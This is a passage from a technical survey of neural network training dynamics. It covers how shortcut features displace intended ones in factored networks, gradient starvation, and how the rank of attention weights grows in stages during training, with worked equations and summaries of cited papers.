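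If a and b are ordinary weights that start at zero, their gradients are in the ratio p to q, so a is always twice b. Training stops at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, where the intended path supplies 20 percent of the prediction. If each path is instead a product of two balanced weights, each path's growth is also proportional to its own current strength:

da/dt = 2ap(1 − pa − qb) and db/dt = 2bq(1 − pa − qb).

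Dividing one equation by the other removes the error and leaves

d(ln a)/d(ln b) = p/q.

With p/q = 2, the shortcut grows a hundredfold in the time the intended path grows tenfold. If both start at 0.001, then a = 1,000b² throughout training, and the prediction reaches its target when 2,000b² + b = 1. This gives b = 0.022, so the intended path supplies about 2 percent of the prediction.

| Starting strength of both paths | Intended path's final share |
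|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 6.8% |
| 0.001 | 2.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.7% |
| 0.000001 | 0.07% |

For small starting strengths, the share is proportional to a₀^(1 − q/p), the same power as for the leftover second channel in the matrix problems above. Here the exponent is 1/2, so starting the weights a hundred times closer to zero cuts the share tenfold.

The two models fit the training data equally well but behave differently when the shortcut changes. If the shortcut input reverses its sign, the unfactored model outputs −0.6 times the correct label and the factored model outputs −0.96 times the correct label. If the shortcut input disappears, both outputs keep the right sign, but the factored model's output is only 0.02 in magnitude, so a little noise could reverse that sign.

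### When more training helps

In the copying task, learning the average doesn't reduce the error in the other 99 directions, so that error keeps driving their growth until the network has learned them. In the two-path task, both paths depend on a single error, 1 − pa − qb. Once the shortcut has brought it to zero, both paths stop changing. Every setting with 2a + b = 1 is a global minimum rather than a point on a plateau, so training longer won't strengthen the other path.

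If the two inputs disagree on some training examples, the shortcut can delay the intended path instead of displacing it. Suppose the shortcut input has the wrong sign in 5 percent of the training examples, so that only the intended path predicts every example correctly. The shortcut still grows first, at around t = 1.7, and removes enough of the error to reduce the intended path's growth rate from 2 to about 0.4. The intended path reaches half strength at about t = 12, instead of 3.5 without the shortcut. This recovery depends on the network having no other way to fit the exceptions, and a large network could memorize them.

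The relation between a and b is the same for any loss that depends only on the prediction, because any such loss gives both paths the same error signal. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, never reaches zero, so both paths keep growing. The shortcut grows faster, and the intended path's share falls from 2.2 percent when the output is 1 to 0.7 percent when it is 10.

### Gradient starvation

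*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect of feature frequency. In the paper's setup, one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some. The network learns the frequent feature first, which shrinks the gradient on examples that contain both and slows learning of the rarer feature.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba et al., 2020) developed this into a theory of cross-entropy training. The gradient from an example is proportional to the probability the network still assigns to the wrong class. Once the network is 99 percent confident in the right class, the example contributes one fiftieth as much as it did at 50 percent, whichever feature produced the confidence. The paper defines features as perpendicular directions of a network linearized around its initial weights. One feature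 starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second.

Their theorem proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly. It assumes the lazy regime, two classes and a small weight-decay penalty, and it applies to an approximation of the training equations. Growth is not multiplicative in the lazy regime, so the theorem covers a different mechanism from the race between factored paths. In the unfactored model above, the intended path's share, q²/(p² + q²), similarly falls as p rises. Factoring reduces that share from 20 percent to 2 percent.

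A small change in the data can lead a network to learn a simple shared signal instead of a more detailed rule. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift opened a narrow straight gap between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

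Spectral decoupling, the proposed remedy, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared outputs of the network. In the linearized equations, this removes the coupling between features. The handwritten digits in Colored-MNIST have a color that predicts the label during training but usually indicates the wrong label at test time. On this dataset, ordinary training reached 23.7 percent test accuracy and spectral decoupling reached 68.4 percent, close to the 73.0 percent of a network trained on gray digits. Both methods scored 9.4 percent on blank images that showed only the color, so the network still learned color under the penalty, but the penalty let it learn shape as well.

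However, color was the better predictor in that training data. It agreed with the label in 80 to 90 percent of examples, while label noise limited shape to 75 percent, so relying on color gave ordinary training a lower loss. The researchers also tuned all the methods with access to the test conditions. Their experiment on telling blond hair from dark hair in celebrity photographs is closer to displacement. Blond men made up only 0.85 percent of the training images. With ordinary training, the model classified 94.6 percent of all test images correctly but only 40.4 percent of those in the group where it did worst. A variant of spectral decoupling with four tuned settings raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2 percent but lowered overall accuracy by three points.

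### The neural race reduction

A network can also favor a shared solution because many tasks use the same weights. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies this in gated deep linear networks, where switches set in advance turn parts of a linear network on or off for each example. Each open path is linear, but the switching lets the whole network compute nonlinear functions such as exclusive-or.

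The gradient for each weight matrix is a sum over all the paths that pass through it. If the data statistics for these paths share the same singular directions, the equations reduce to one small system per direction, as they do in an ordinary linear network. Signal strength still matters, but a matrix also learns faster when more trained paths run through it.

The main example has M input domains and M output domains, and each task connects one input domain to one output domain. A network could give every connection its own hidden pathway or send them all through one. If P connections share a hidden pathway, its hidden weights learn at a rate proportional to P/M² and its outer weights at a rate proportional to √P/M². With ten domains on each side, the hidden weights of a single shared pathway learn 100 times as fast as those of separate pathways, and the outer weights 10 times as fast, at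 equal weights and error. When pathways with different amounts of sharing coexist, the most shared one reduces the error first and leaves little for the others to learn.

In this task the shared solution is the one that generalizes, because a network that maps every input domain to a common representation can handle connections it never saw in training. Saxe and colleagues tested this with rotated and scrambled versions of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using 10,000 tasks for the digits and 1,600 for the photographs. Once training covered about 40 percent of the connections, networks performed nearly as well on untrained connections as on trained ones, but only if their initial weights were small. With large initial weights, networks were still accurate on trained connections, but they learned separate representations and failed on untrained ones. Small initialization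 therefore helps here, although it hurt the intended path in the two-path calculation.

Because the researchers chose the switches, the reduction alone doesn't show which pathways an ordinary network would form. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the analysis to ReLU networks on a task with several contexts. The pathway that learns fastest there is active for every example. After it finishes, pathways that serve two contexts learn what remains, and those that serve a single context stay inactive, even when all of them train at once.

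#### Head starts and step sizes

Two paths with equally strong signals can also end up unequal if one has a head start, and depth makes this much more likely. At depth two, the ratio of their strengths, a and b, never changes. At depth three, the equation for products of several matrices instead keeps the difference between a^(−1/3) and b^(−1/3) constant. Starting strengths of 0.001 and 0.0009 lead to a final split of about 70 to 30. If both start a thousand times smaller, the split is 99 to 1.

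*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that freezing one of two pathways for the first 15 epochs (passes through the data) made the other take over more of the features, and that the effect was larger in deeper networks. Freezing it from epoch 100 to 115 had no effect. According to *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025), one unit in a network with two hidden units takes over completely only if it finishes learning before the other begins. Whether it does depends on how unbalanced the two layers' initial weights are.

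All of these results assume very small steps. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that larger steps can undo the takeover. Gradient descent with step size η can't settle at a minimum where the loss's greatest curvature exceeds 2/η. Splitting a signal equally among H parallel paths of depth L multiplies that curvature by H^(2/L − 1), compared with keeping it all in one. For two paths of depth 20 and a signal of strength one, the curvature drops from 20 to 10.7. At step sizes between 0.1 and about 0.19, one path first takes over as usual, and then oscillations in the loss move part of the signal back to the other. Kim and Lee saw the same sequence in a small tanh network.

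This doesn't help the intended path in the two-path example. The theorem applies to parallel paths that receive the same input, and it requires a depth above two because the factor is exactly one at depth two.

### Available and predictive features

The calculations treat signal strength as a known number, but in an experiment with images, researchers have to decide what makes one feature stronger or easier to learn than another.

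In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the shape of the decision boundary it needs. Their simple feature is a coordinate on which one threshold separates the classes. Their complex features are coordinates on which the classes alternate in bands, so five bands need four thresholds. Each feature predicted the label perfectly. They shuffled a feature's values across examples to test whether a trained network used it. Performance fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature but did not change when they shuffled all the complex ones, even when there were 249 of them.

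They also proved a version of this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple coordinate, one three-band coordinate and many coordinates of pure noise. After a few steps, the weights on the simple coordinate exceed those on the three-band coordinate by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates. The proof fixes the output weights and trains only the first layer, so the result doesn't depend on two layers growing together.

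The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive. Shah and colleagues added noise so that the simple feature could predict only 95 percent of labels, while each seven-band feature still predicted all of them. Fully connected networks ignored the banded features and reached about 95 percent test accuracy, though the same networks reached 100 percent when the researchers removed the simple feature. The two-path calculation doesn't predict this outcome, because the remaining errors should keep strengthening the better path. Training accuracy was above 98 percent, which suggests that the networks fitted many of the exceptions some other way.

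Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. Earlier work had often mixed the two. They generated data from a core feature that was right 90 percent of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often than that, and made the shortcut more available by scaling it up in the input. They then compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much a statistically optimal classifier would.

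When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the other feature, they favored it even when it was right only 85 percent of the time. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with ReLU or tanh units than in linear ones. On images of a colored circle and a colored square, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied on whichever shape covered more pixels, even if that shape was less predictive. In photographs of birds, making the background smaller or removing its color improved accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings.

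Linear networks were relatively unbiased in these experiments, which seems to conflict with the two-path calculation. The difference may come from the data, where the core feature and the shortcut disagreed on some examples. A linear network therefore still had an error to correct, as in the case with 5 percent of exceptions. Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks have no availability bias, but the theorem covers only the lazy regime with tightly clustered data. Their linear predictor still weights features by signal strength there, and would give the same 80 to 20 split as the unfactored model. They measure bias by whether rescaling a feature changes the predictor's shape. For a linear network, rescaling only multiplies the predictor by a constant, which the measure ignores. ReLU networks do show a bias by this measure, though it first appears in the ninth derivative.

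*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) drops the assumption of tight clusters and finds a bias in linear networks too. It studies the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel's leading eigenfunctions are the patterns the network learns fastest, and in the paper's model these belong to the clusters with the most examples. Large clusters can also dominate after training. Suppose two clusters contain 95 and 5 percent of the examples, and their centers lie in perpendicular directions at distance one from the origin. The paper's formula gives the larger cluster's direction 7.2 times the weight of the other when the variance within clusters is 0.5 in each direction, but almost equal weight when the variance is 0.001.

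Those final weights are the best linear fit to the data, so any method that fully minimizes the loss would reach them. Implicit bias therefore doesn't explain this reliance on the shortcut, and neither longer training nor a different optimizer would remove it. Lim and colleagues show that spectral decoupling leaves the ratio of the weights unchanged under squared error. For a pretrained ResNet-18, they report that labels based on shortcuts align better with the leading eigenfunctions than the true labels do. However, they chose those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the comparison is not an independent test of which features the network is biased toward.

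*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that on a version of Colored-MNIST, color dominates early in training and digit shape later, although noise in the data can keep color dominant. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) varies how reliably a texture predicts the label at the start of training. Networks that first saw a highly predictive texture often failed later when texture and object disagreed. Making the texture less predictive helped, but degrading the image did not if the texture still predicted the label. Fine-tuning on data rich in shortcuts could quickly erase the benefit. An early advantage for the intended rule may therefore last only while later data continue to support that rule.

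### Simple features and low-rank weights

Most of these experiments measured behavior. Shah, Hermann, Pezeshki and their colleagues changed the inputs and recorded predictions, while Lim and colleagues measured kernel alignment. None of these measurements shows that a shortcut occupies a low-rank part of the weights.

A simpler rule does not always need a lower-rank weight matrix. In the banded data, the single-threshold feature is simpler than the seven-band feature, but each depends on one input coordinate. A ReLU network can compute either one with a rank-one first-layer matrix, in which every hidden unit reads that coordinate and only the thresholds differ. Copying 100 inputs needs rank 100, even though it is a linear rule and so about as simple as a rule can be in the sense of decision boundaries.

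The connection is firmer for networks that start with small weights. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that early in training, some hidden units of a two-layer network line up with a few directions, while the rest stay much smaller. These directions depend on the data but not on the number of units. The first-layer weight matrix is then close to a matrix whose rank is at most the number of these directions. The proof uses a slightly smoothed ReLU and an odd number of input dimensions. For data with an exclusive-or pattern, it also shows that the bias grows stronger late in training, provided that a four-unit network converges as it does in the paper's experiments.

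*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* tests the link to weights by intervening on them. The training images, designed by Shah and colleagues, join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half is enough to determine the label. In a four-layer network, the top two singular directions of the first layer detected the digit and carried little signal from the photograph. The paper then trained a new network on the same images while blocking the top three input directions of every weight matrix from the previous round, and repeated this many times.

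At first, swapping the digits for those of the other class made almost every prediction wrong, while swapping the photographs made almost no difference. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors above 60 percent. Flattening each matrix into a vector and blocking that vector's direction did not have this effect, so the singular directions mattered.

The digit shortcut used more than one rank-one channel, though. After the first digit detectors were blocked, the network learned finer and finer curves in the digits for several rounds before it began to use the photographs. The method also didn't work on larger image classifiers. Combining networks from successive rounds gave 30.4 percent accuracy on a related task, against 29.8 percent for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. One likely reason is that a large network can represent the same feature in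 a new direction perpendicular to the blocked ones.

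## How rank grows in attention layers during training

A fully connected layer multiplies every input by the same matrix, but an attention head computes its averaging weights from the tokens, so the growth equation of Saxe and colleagues doesn't apply to it directly. Three theories extend the analysis to attention with different simplifications. One assumes the weight matrices are diagonal, another drops the softmax when deriving the course of training, and the third keeps full matrices and the softmax but covers only one layer with one output.

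### Diagonal weight matrices

In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà and colleagues study transformers of any depth in which the query, key, value and output matrices are diagonal and are the only weights trained. Each head then depends on these weights only through the products of matching query and key entries and of matching value and output entries. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its nonzero diagonal entries, so rank grows whenever another of these products moves away from zero.

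If p and q are the two factors of one product, gradient flow gives

dp/dt = qg and dq/dt = pg,

where g is the rate at which the loss falls as pq increases. These are the equations for one channel of a two-layer linear network, with g in place of the remaining error s − pq. In a transformer, g can depend on all the other weights.

While the weights are close to zero, g hardly changes, so p + q grows like e^(gt). If g is negative, p − q grows instead and the product becomes negative. If the weights start at a small scale α, the product with the largest |g| reaches order 1 after a time of about ln(1/α)/|g|. The loss then falls within a time that doesn't depend on α, and the network settles near a stationary point where only this product is nonzero. Every g has a different value there, so the remaining products start growing at different rates than before.

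Products carry their growth from one stage into the next. Suppose two products start with g = 2 and g = 1, with time measured in units of ln(1/α). The first becomes active at time 0.5, when the second has grown from α to α^0.5. If the second still has g = 1 at the new stationary point, it becomes active at time 1. If its g has changed to −1, its weights must first undo their earlier growth, and it becomes active only at time 2. The order of learning can differ from the order of the initial gradients because each stage can change g for the products that are still inactive.

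The theorem holds in the limit as α goes to zero. It states that the weights stay near one stationary point for most of each stage and that at most one new product becomes active between stages. In each stage, then, at most one head in one layer gains rank, and it gains at most one, either in its query-key product or in its value-output product. Li and colleagues fully proved only the first stage of greedy low-rank learning for full matrices. The diagonal theorem covers every stage and allows nonlinear networks, but it makes stronger assumptions about the path:

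- No two products become active at the same moment.
- Each stationary point is a strict local minimum with respect to the weights that are already active.
- After a new product becomes active, small disturbances don't change where the network settles.

The second assumption excludes plain cross-entropy, under which the weights may grow forever. The activation functions must also be smooth, which rules out ReLU but allows GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU common in transformers.

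Within each attention head, the value-output product must become active before the query-key product does. While the value-output product is zero, the head's output is zero wherever it attends, so changing the query-key product doesn't affect the loss.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the theorem on a single diagonal head trained to imitate another, using 1,000 random sequences of ten tokens. As they reduced the initial scale from 0.1 to 10⁻³², the loss curves approached a staircase, with some steps already clear at 0.01. When they added noise to the active weights in the middle of a plateau, training soon returned those weights to their previous values, as the second assumption requires.

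The architecture fixes the singular directions of diagonal matrices in advance, so the theorem can describe how many directions a head uses but not how training finds a direction that mixes coordinates.

### Vision and language models

The same researchers trained ordinary transformers, including their feed-forward layers, with full matrices, default initial weights, the Adam optimizer and cross-entropy loss. They trained vision transformers on the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. They measured the stable rank of the change in each head's query-key and value-output products.

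In all of these models, the stable rank of the change rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial matrices. The growth was easier to see on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the rank of the change stayed closer to its early value. The CIFAR models had heads of dimension 128 in a network of width 512, so the change in a query-key product could have had a rank of up to 256. Plain stochastic gradient descent gave similar results on CIFAR, so the pattern doesn't depend on Adam. No run used weight decay or dropout, so neither caused the pattern. Smaller initial weights lowered the final rank and made the stages more distinct.

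These results support the view that rank increases gradually, but they don't show that it increases one direction at a time. Stable rank can miss weaker directions, and an average over heads can rise smoothly even if individual heads gain their directions one by one.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) adds evidence that full transformers learn in stages. Models with one and two blocks learned in similar stages, though the first stage was less distinct with two. Removing weight decay made almost no difference. When one position had a weight of 0.7 in the task and another 0.3, the models still learned in stages, and heads attended more to the position with the larger weight. These experiments show stages in the models' predictions and attention patterns, but they did not measure the rank of the weights.

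### Small networks inside larger ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain plateaus without requiring diagonal weights. They treat a layer as a sum of interchangeable units: neurons in a fully connected layer, kernels in a convolutional layer and heads in an attention layer.

Suppose a network with one head has trained until its gradient is zero but can't fit the data. A network with two heads computes the same outputs if both heads use the original query and key matrices, and one gets 0.3 times the original value matrix and the other 0.7 times. Each head's gradient is equal or proportional to the original one, so it is also zero, and the copied solution is a stationary point of the larger network. It is usually a saddle point, because the loss can fall if the two heads become different.

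If two heads start out identical, gradient flow keeps them identical, because both receive the same gradient. The weight settings where the two heads are identical form an invariant manifold, which is a set that gradient flow never leaves once inside. On this manifold, a two-head network keeps behaving like a network with one head.

Staged learning occurs when training stays close to these manifolds. Training leaves a saddle point where the network acts as if it had h units, then stays near a manifold with h + 1 effective units until it reaches the next saddle point.

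If a unit with zero weights always outputs zero, adding such a unit also preserves a stationary point. This holds for linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights instead of passing them through a softmax. It fails for a softmax head with a single value matrix, because zero queries and keys produce uniform attention, so the value matrix can immediately start learning from the average of the input tokens. If the head has separate value and output matrices and both are zero, its gradient is zero again.

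The existence results cover deep networks and softmax attention, but they don't show that training visits these saddle points. Zhang, Saxe and Latham study whether it does by analyzing two-layer networks near small initial weights, partly with heuristic arguments. They find that staged learning can arise in two ways.

### Separation by direction and by head

In a two-layer linear network, the data separate the stages. As in the earlier derivation, each singular direction grows at its own rate, and that rate is the same in every hidden unit. If the weights start at scale ε, then by the time the leading direction has reached ordinary size, the weights along the second direction have reached about

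ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

In linear attention, differences in the heads' random initial weights make them grow in separate stages. A head's output contains a product of value, key and query weights, so when these weights are near zero, the growth of each depends on the product of the other two. The simplest equation with this behavior is dv/dt = v². If two heads follow it from initial strengths of 0.001 and 0.0009, the second has reached only 0.009 when the first reaches 1. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would have reached 0.9. A small initial lead had a similar effect on the two paths of depth three in the previous section.

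For models that are quadratic in their key and query weights and have a single output, Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that when one unit reaches ordinary size, all the others are almost surely still of order ε. They assume that the matrix of data statistics that drives early growth is symmetric and has both positive and negative eigenvalues.

| | Separation by direction | Separation by head |
|---|---|---|
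| Typical model | Two-layer linear network | Linear attention with separate queries and keys |
| Source of the different growth times | Unequal singular values in the data | Unequal initial weights |
| Size of the rest after the first rise | ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) | Order ε |
| Weights after the first rise | Every unit uses the same direction | One head is large and the rest are near zero |
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
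| Equal singular values | Only the first plateau remains | Plateaus are shorter but remain |

The researchers used simulations to test the predictions in the last two rows of the table. They gave a linear network and a linear-attention model three directions with strengths in the ratio 1 to ½ to ⅓. Widening the linear network barely changed its loss curve, because all its units grow along the same directions. Adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus, because with more random draws the largest initial values lie closer together, so the next head starts less far behind.

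When all three directions had equal strength, the linear network learned them together after its first plateau. The attention model still learned in stages, although the plateaus were shorter. A model with several heads could therefore still learn directions one at a time on tasks such as copying, where all directions are equally strong.

Training can also proceed in stages from large initial weights if they are close to an invariant manifold with too few effective units to fit the data. When the researchers started a linear network with large low-rank weights plus a little noise, the loss fell immediately and only later reached plateaus. Large random weights of full rank are far from any such manifold. As the researchers increased the scale of ordinary random weights, the plateaus shrank, though at intermediate scales the network still learned roughly from simple to complex.

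A network can develop rank-one weights without going through this sequence. Two-layer tanh networks at first train like linear ones, so their weights align with one direction. But once the weights are large enough for the tanh's nonlinearity to matter, gradient flow can pull them off that direction, and nothing then leads the network to the next saddle point. For deep networks, Zhang, Saxe and Latham only conjecture which kind of separation each layer shows. They leave open which layers of a transformer gain units when its function becomes more complex.

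### Merged and separate queries and keys

An earlier analysis of linear attention shows how much the stages depend on keeping the query and key matrices separate. Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained models on in-context linear regression in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (2025). Each prompt contains several pairs (x, y) with y = wᵀx, followed by a new x whose y the model must predict. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs.

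Let β be the average of yx over the pairs in the prompt. If each head has one merged query-key matrix U and a value weight m, the prediction is a sum over heads of

m · βᵀUx.

If each head instead has a separate key vector k and query vector q, the sum is over

m · (βᵀk)(qᵀx).

With as many heads as x has entries, both versions can represent the same predictions. From small initial weights, they also converge to the same solution, which is approximately ordinary least squares.

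The merged model's loss has one long plateau followed by one drop. Each head is the product of a number m and a matrix U, and the model is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one output. Such a network has only one direction to learn, which here is the entire matrix U flattened into a vector. With long prompts, the learned matrix approaches the inverse of the input covariance matrix, which has full rank. The merged model therefore learns all the directions of the query-key matrix in a single drop.

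The model with separate key and query weights learns the eigenvectors of the input covariance one at a time, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. When x has D entries, the loss drops D times, and at each drop the key and query vectors of one head align with a new eigenvector. The random initial weights determine which head learns each one. The model can implement 2^D different functions at stationary points of the loss, one for each set of learned eigenvectors, but training from small weights visits only D + 1 of them. The time needed to learn an eigenvector scales as one over the square of its eigenvalue.

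In one simulation, the inputs had four entries and their covariance matrix had eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For very long prompts, the loss on each plateau is the sum of the eigenvalues not yet learned, so it goes from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and finally 0. The simulation used 31 pairs per prompt, for which the paper's formula gives 1, 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14, and the measured plateaus matched these values well. A model stopped on the third plateau has learned two eigenvectors and performs regression using only those two components of x.

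Many theoretical studies merge the query and key matrices to make attention easier to analyze. Comparing the merged and separate forms suggests that merging can remove the stages in which rank grows, even though it doesn't change what the model can compute.

In practice, each head has many key and query dimensions. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also trained heads with R pairs of key and query vectors that shared one value weight. With eight input dimensions and R = 2, the loss showed clear plateaus when the model had learned zero, two, four and six eigenvectors. With R = 4, clear plateaus appeared only at zero and four. Once a head's value weight has grown, the other pairs in that head receive larger gradients and soon grow too.

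The difference in length follows from the growth equations. A new head starts with three small factors, so its waiting time is proportional to 1/ε. In a head whose value weight has already grown, a new pair has only two small factors, so its waiting time is proportional to ln(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, 1/ε is 100 and ln(1/ε) is about 4.6. Directions inside a head may therefore appear one after another, as in the diagonal theorem, but with pauses too short to stand out in the loss curve.

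Softmax versions of both models behaved similarly: the loss dropped once with merged matrices and several times with separate rank-one matrices. The optimizer also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) finds that a linear-attention model trained with an idealized form of Muon learns all its heads at the same time.

### Value weights before queries and keys

Uniform attention averages the earlier y values. In in-context regression, this average doesn't help predict the next y because the vectors x and w are random with mean zero, so a head has to develop its value, key and query weights together. When the average does predict the target, a softmax head can train its value weights first. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) analyzes this case.

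The model has one softmax attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer with tanh units. It classifies sequences as 1 or −1 using a single number computed at the last position. All weights are initialized from a normal distribution with standard deviation ε, and the loss is exp(−yf), where y is the label and f is the output.

With tiny weights, all attention scores are close to zero and the tanh is nearly linear. The output is then approximately

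f ≈ w₂ᵀW₁W_V x̄,

where x̄ is the average of the tokens and W₁ and w₂ are the feed-forward weights. This expression has three small factors, so it is of order ε³. The effect of the attention scores also includes W_Q and W_K and is therefore of order ε⁵. Differentiating with respect to one factor removes one power of ε, which leaves gradients of order ε² for W_V, W₁ and w₂ and of order ε⁴ for W_Q and W_K. At ε = 0.01, the queries and keys receive gradients roughly 10,000 times smaller.

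During this first stage, the data affect training only through one vector,

v ∝ Σᵢ yᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is token j of sequence i. It is the sum of all tokens at all positions, with a plus sign for sequences in one class and a minus sign for the other. Take the training phrases "good film" and "good plot" with label 1, and "bad film" and "bad plot" with label −1. The contributions of "film" and "plot" cancel, so v points from "bad" toward "good". Now suppose that the labels separate "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". If the token vectors contain no position information, the two sums cancel completely and v is zero, so the first stage has no signal from which to learn the difference.

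Gradient flow in this stage increases the quantity

E = w₂ᵀW₁W_V v.

Chen and Luo show that once E is positive, it grows at a rate of at least 3E^(4/3), the same power that Arora and colleagues found for products of three matrices. Under this approximation, E almost surely becomes infinite in finite time. In the actual network, the three sets of weights therefore leave the region near zero after a time of order 1/ε. Chen and Luo also prove that W_V condenses: its growing part responds only to inputs along v, so the value matrix acts as a rank-one matrix.

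The condensation proof also requires that, at some point in training, the contributions of the individual hidden units all have the same sign and the corresponding weight vectors are all less than 90 degrees apart. These conditions persist once they hold, but Chen and Luo don't prove that training reaches them. In a synthetic experiment, the proportion of the conditions that held approached 100 percent within about 200 steps.

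### The later collapse of queries and keys

The second stage requires an assumption too. Chen and Luo suppose that W_V, W₁ and w₂ come nearly to rest at the best fit they can achieve with uniform attention, while W_Q and W_K are still small. Treating the other weights as fixed, they obtain

dW_Q/dt = W_K Fᵀ and dW_K/dt = W_Q F.

These equations have the same form as those for a two-layer linear network near zero, with F in place of the input-output correlations. The query and key matrices therefore grow fastest along the leading singular direction of F. If the largest singular value of F is unique, each matrix, divided by its norm, approaches rank one. If k singular values tie for the largest, the limit has rank at most k.

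The matrix F also shows how the first stage affects the second. Let a be the direction that the value and feed-forward weights have learned to read, and let Sᵢ be the covariance of the tokens within sequence i. Up to a constant, F is the sum over sequences of

yᵢ · lossᵢ · x_last (Sᵢa)ᵀ,

where x_last is the last token and lossᵢ is the current loss on that sequence. Queries respond to the last token, and keys respond to tokens that differ from the rest of the sequence along a. If the tokens within each sequence don't vary along a, then F is zero and attention has no signal to follow. What attention learns next thus depends on the summary that the value weights learned first.

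The rank result is asymptotic, but the equations hold only while W_Q and W_K are small. If the second singular value of F is close to the first, the weights can grow too large for the equations to hold before their component along the leading direction dominates.

Chen and Luo call the second stage rank collapse, whereas in the other two theories rank grows. Both descriptions can fit the same event, because when one direction outgrows the initial noise, the effective rank falls toward one while the number of directions that affect the output rises from zero to one.

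Chen and Luo tested their account on a synthetic task that imitates simple language modeling. They trained a one-layer model with cross-entropy loss and the AdamW optimizer, neither of which their theory covers. The loss first dropped quickly while the effective rank of the value and feed-forward weights fell and the queries and keys barely changed. During the plateau that followed, the singular directions of the value and feed-forward weights stayed almost fixed, and the effective rank of the queries and keys then dropped sharply. A two-layer model with GELU units and residual connections followed the same sequence on WikiText, though it lacked the layer normalization that transformers normally use.

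The experiments confirm the order of events and the drop in effective rank. They give less support for the specific direction v, because the main measurements compare weight vectors with one another rather than with the label-weighted sum. The proofs cover only two classes and one output. With one output, the early training signal for the value path is a single vector, so a rank-one result is expected. With more classes, each class would contribute its own label-weighted sum, and these sums would form a matrix. The value path would then show a rank-one stage only if one singular value of that matrix were clearly larger than the rest.

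Related analyses also find that the value path learns first, though under different conditions. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves that two outer weight matrices approach a rank-one structure while W_Q and W_K remain of order ε. This takes time of order ln(1/ε) rather than 1/ε, as expected for a path with two small factors instead of three.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) studies a task in which the model has to recall a token from its context despite noise. The model merges the query and key weights into one matrix, and all its matrices start at exactly zero. The feed-forward weights learn first, from the noise, and the value matrix follows. Attention stays close to uniform during this time, and the early update to the query-key matrix is only of order 1/N², where N is roughly the number of different tokens. The value matrix learns to approximate the identity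 on all tokens, which requires full rank. Value weights can therefore learn before queries and keys without being restricted to rank one.

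## Why transformers learn token averages before token positions

An attention head whose queries and keys are close to zero attends almost uniformly. If it can attend to the whole input, its attention matrix is nearly rank-one, and every position receives nearly the same vector, W_OW_V x̄, where x̄ is the average of the token vectors. Shuffling the tokens leaves x̄ unchanged. This remains true when position vectors are added to the tokens, because the position vectors have the same average in every sequence of a given length. The head can therefore help fit a target that depends on which tokens occur and how often, but it contributes little when the target depends on where they occur.

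Suppose the target is the token at one position among n independent tokens. The average includes that token with weight 1/n, and the best linear prediction from the average explains only 1/n of the target's variance, or 1 percent when n is 100. The average predicts the target better when the tokens are correlated, as in the earlier copying calculation, where the network learned the shared signal first.

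In a language model, the uniform attention table has full rank, as in the earlier three-token example. But each row is still an average, so within one layer no position receives information about the order of the tokens before it.

Some information reaches the output without passing through this average. A bias in the output layer can encode the overall frequency of each token. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so each position keeps information about its own token regardless of what attention does. What a transformer learns before attention becomes selective depends on which of these routes it has and which of them reduces the loss.

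### A two-state Markov chain

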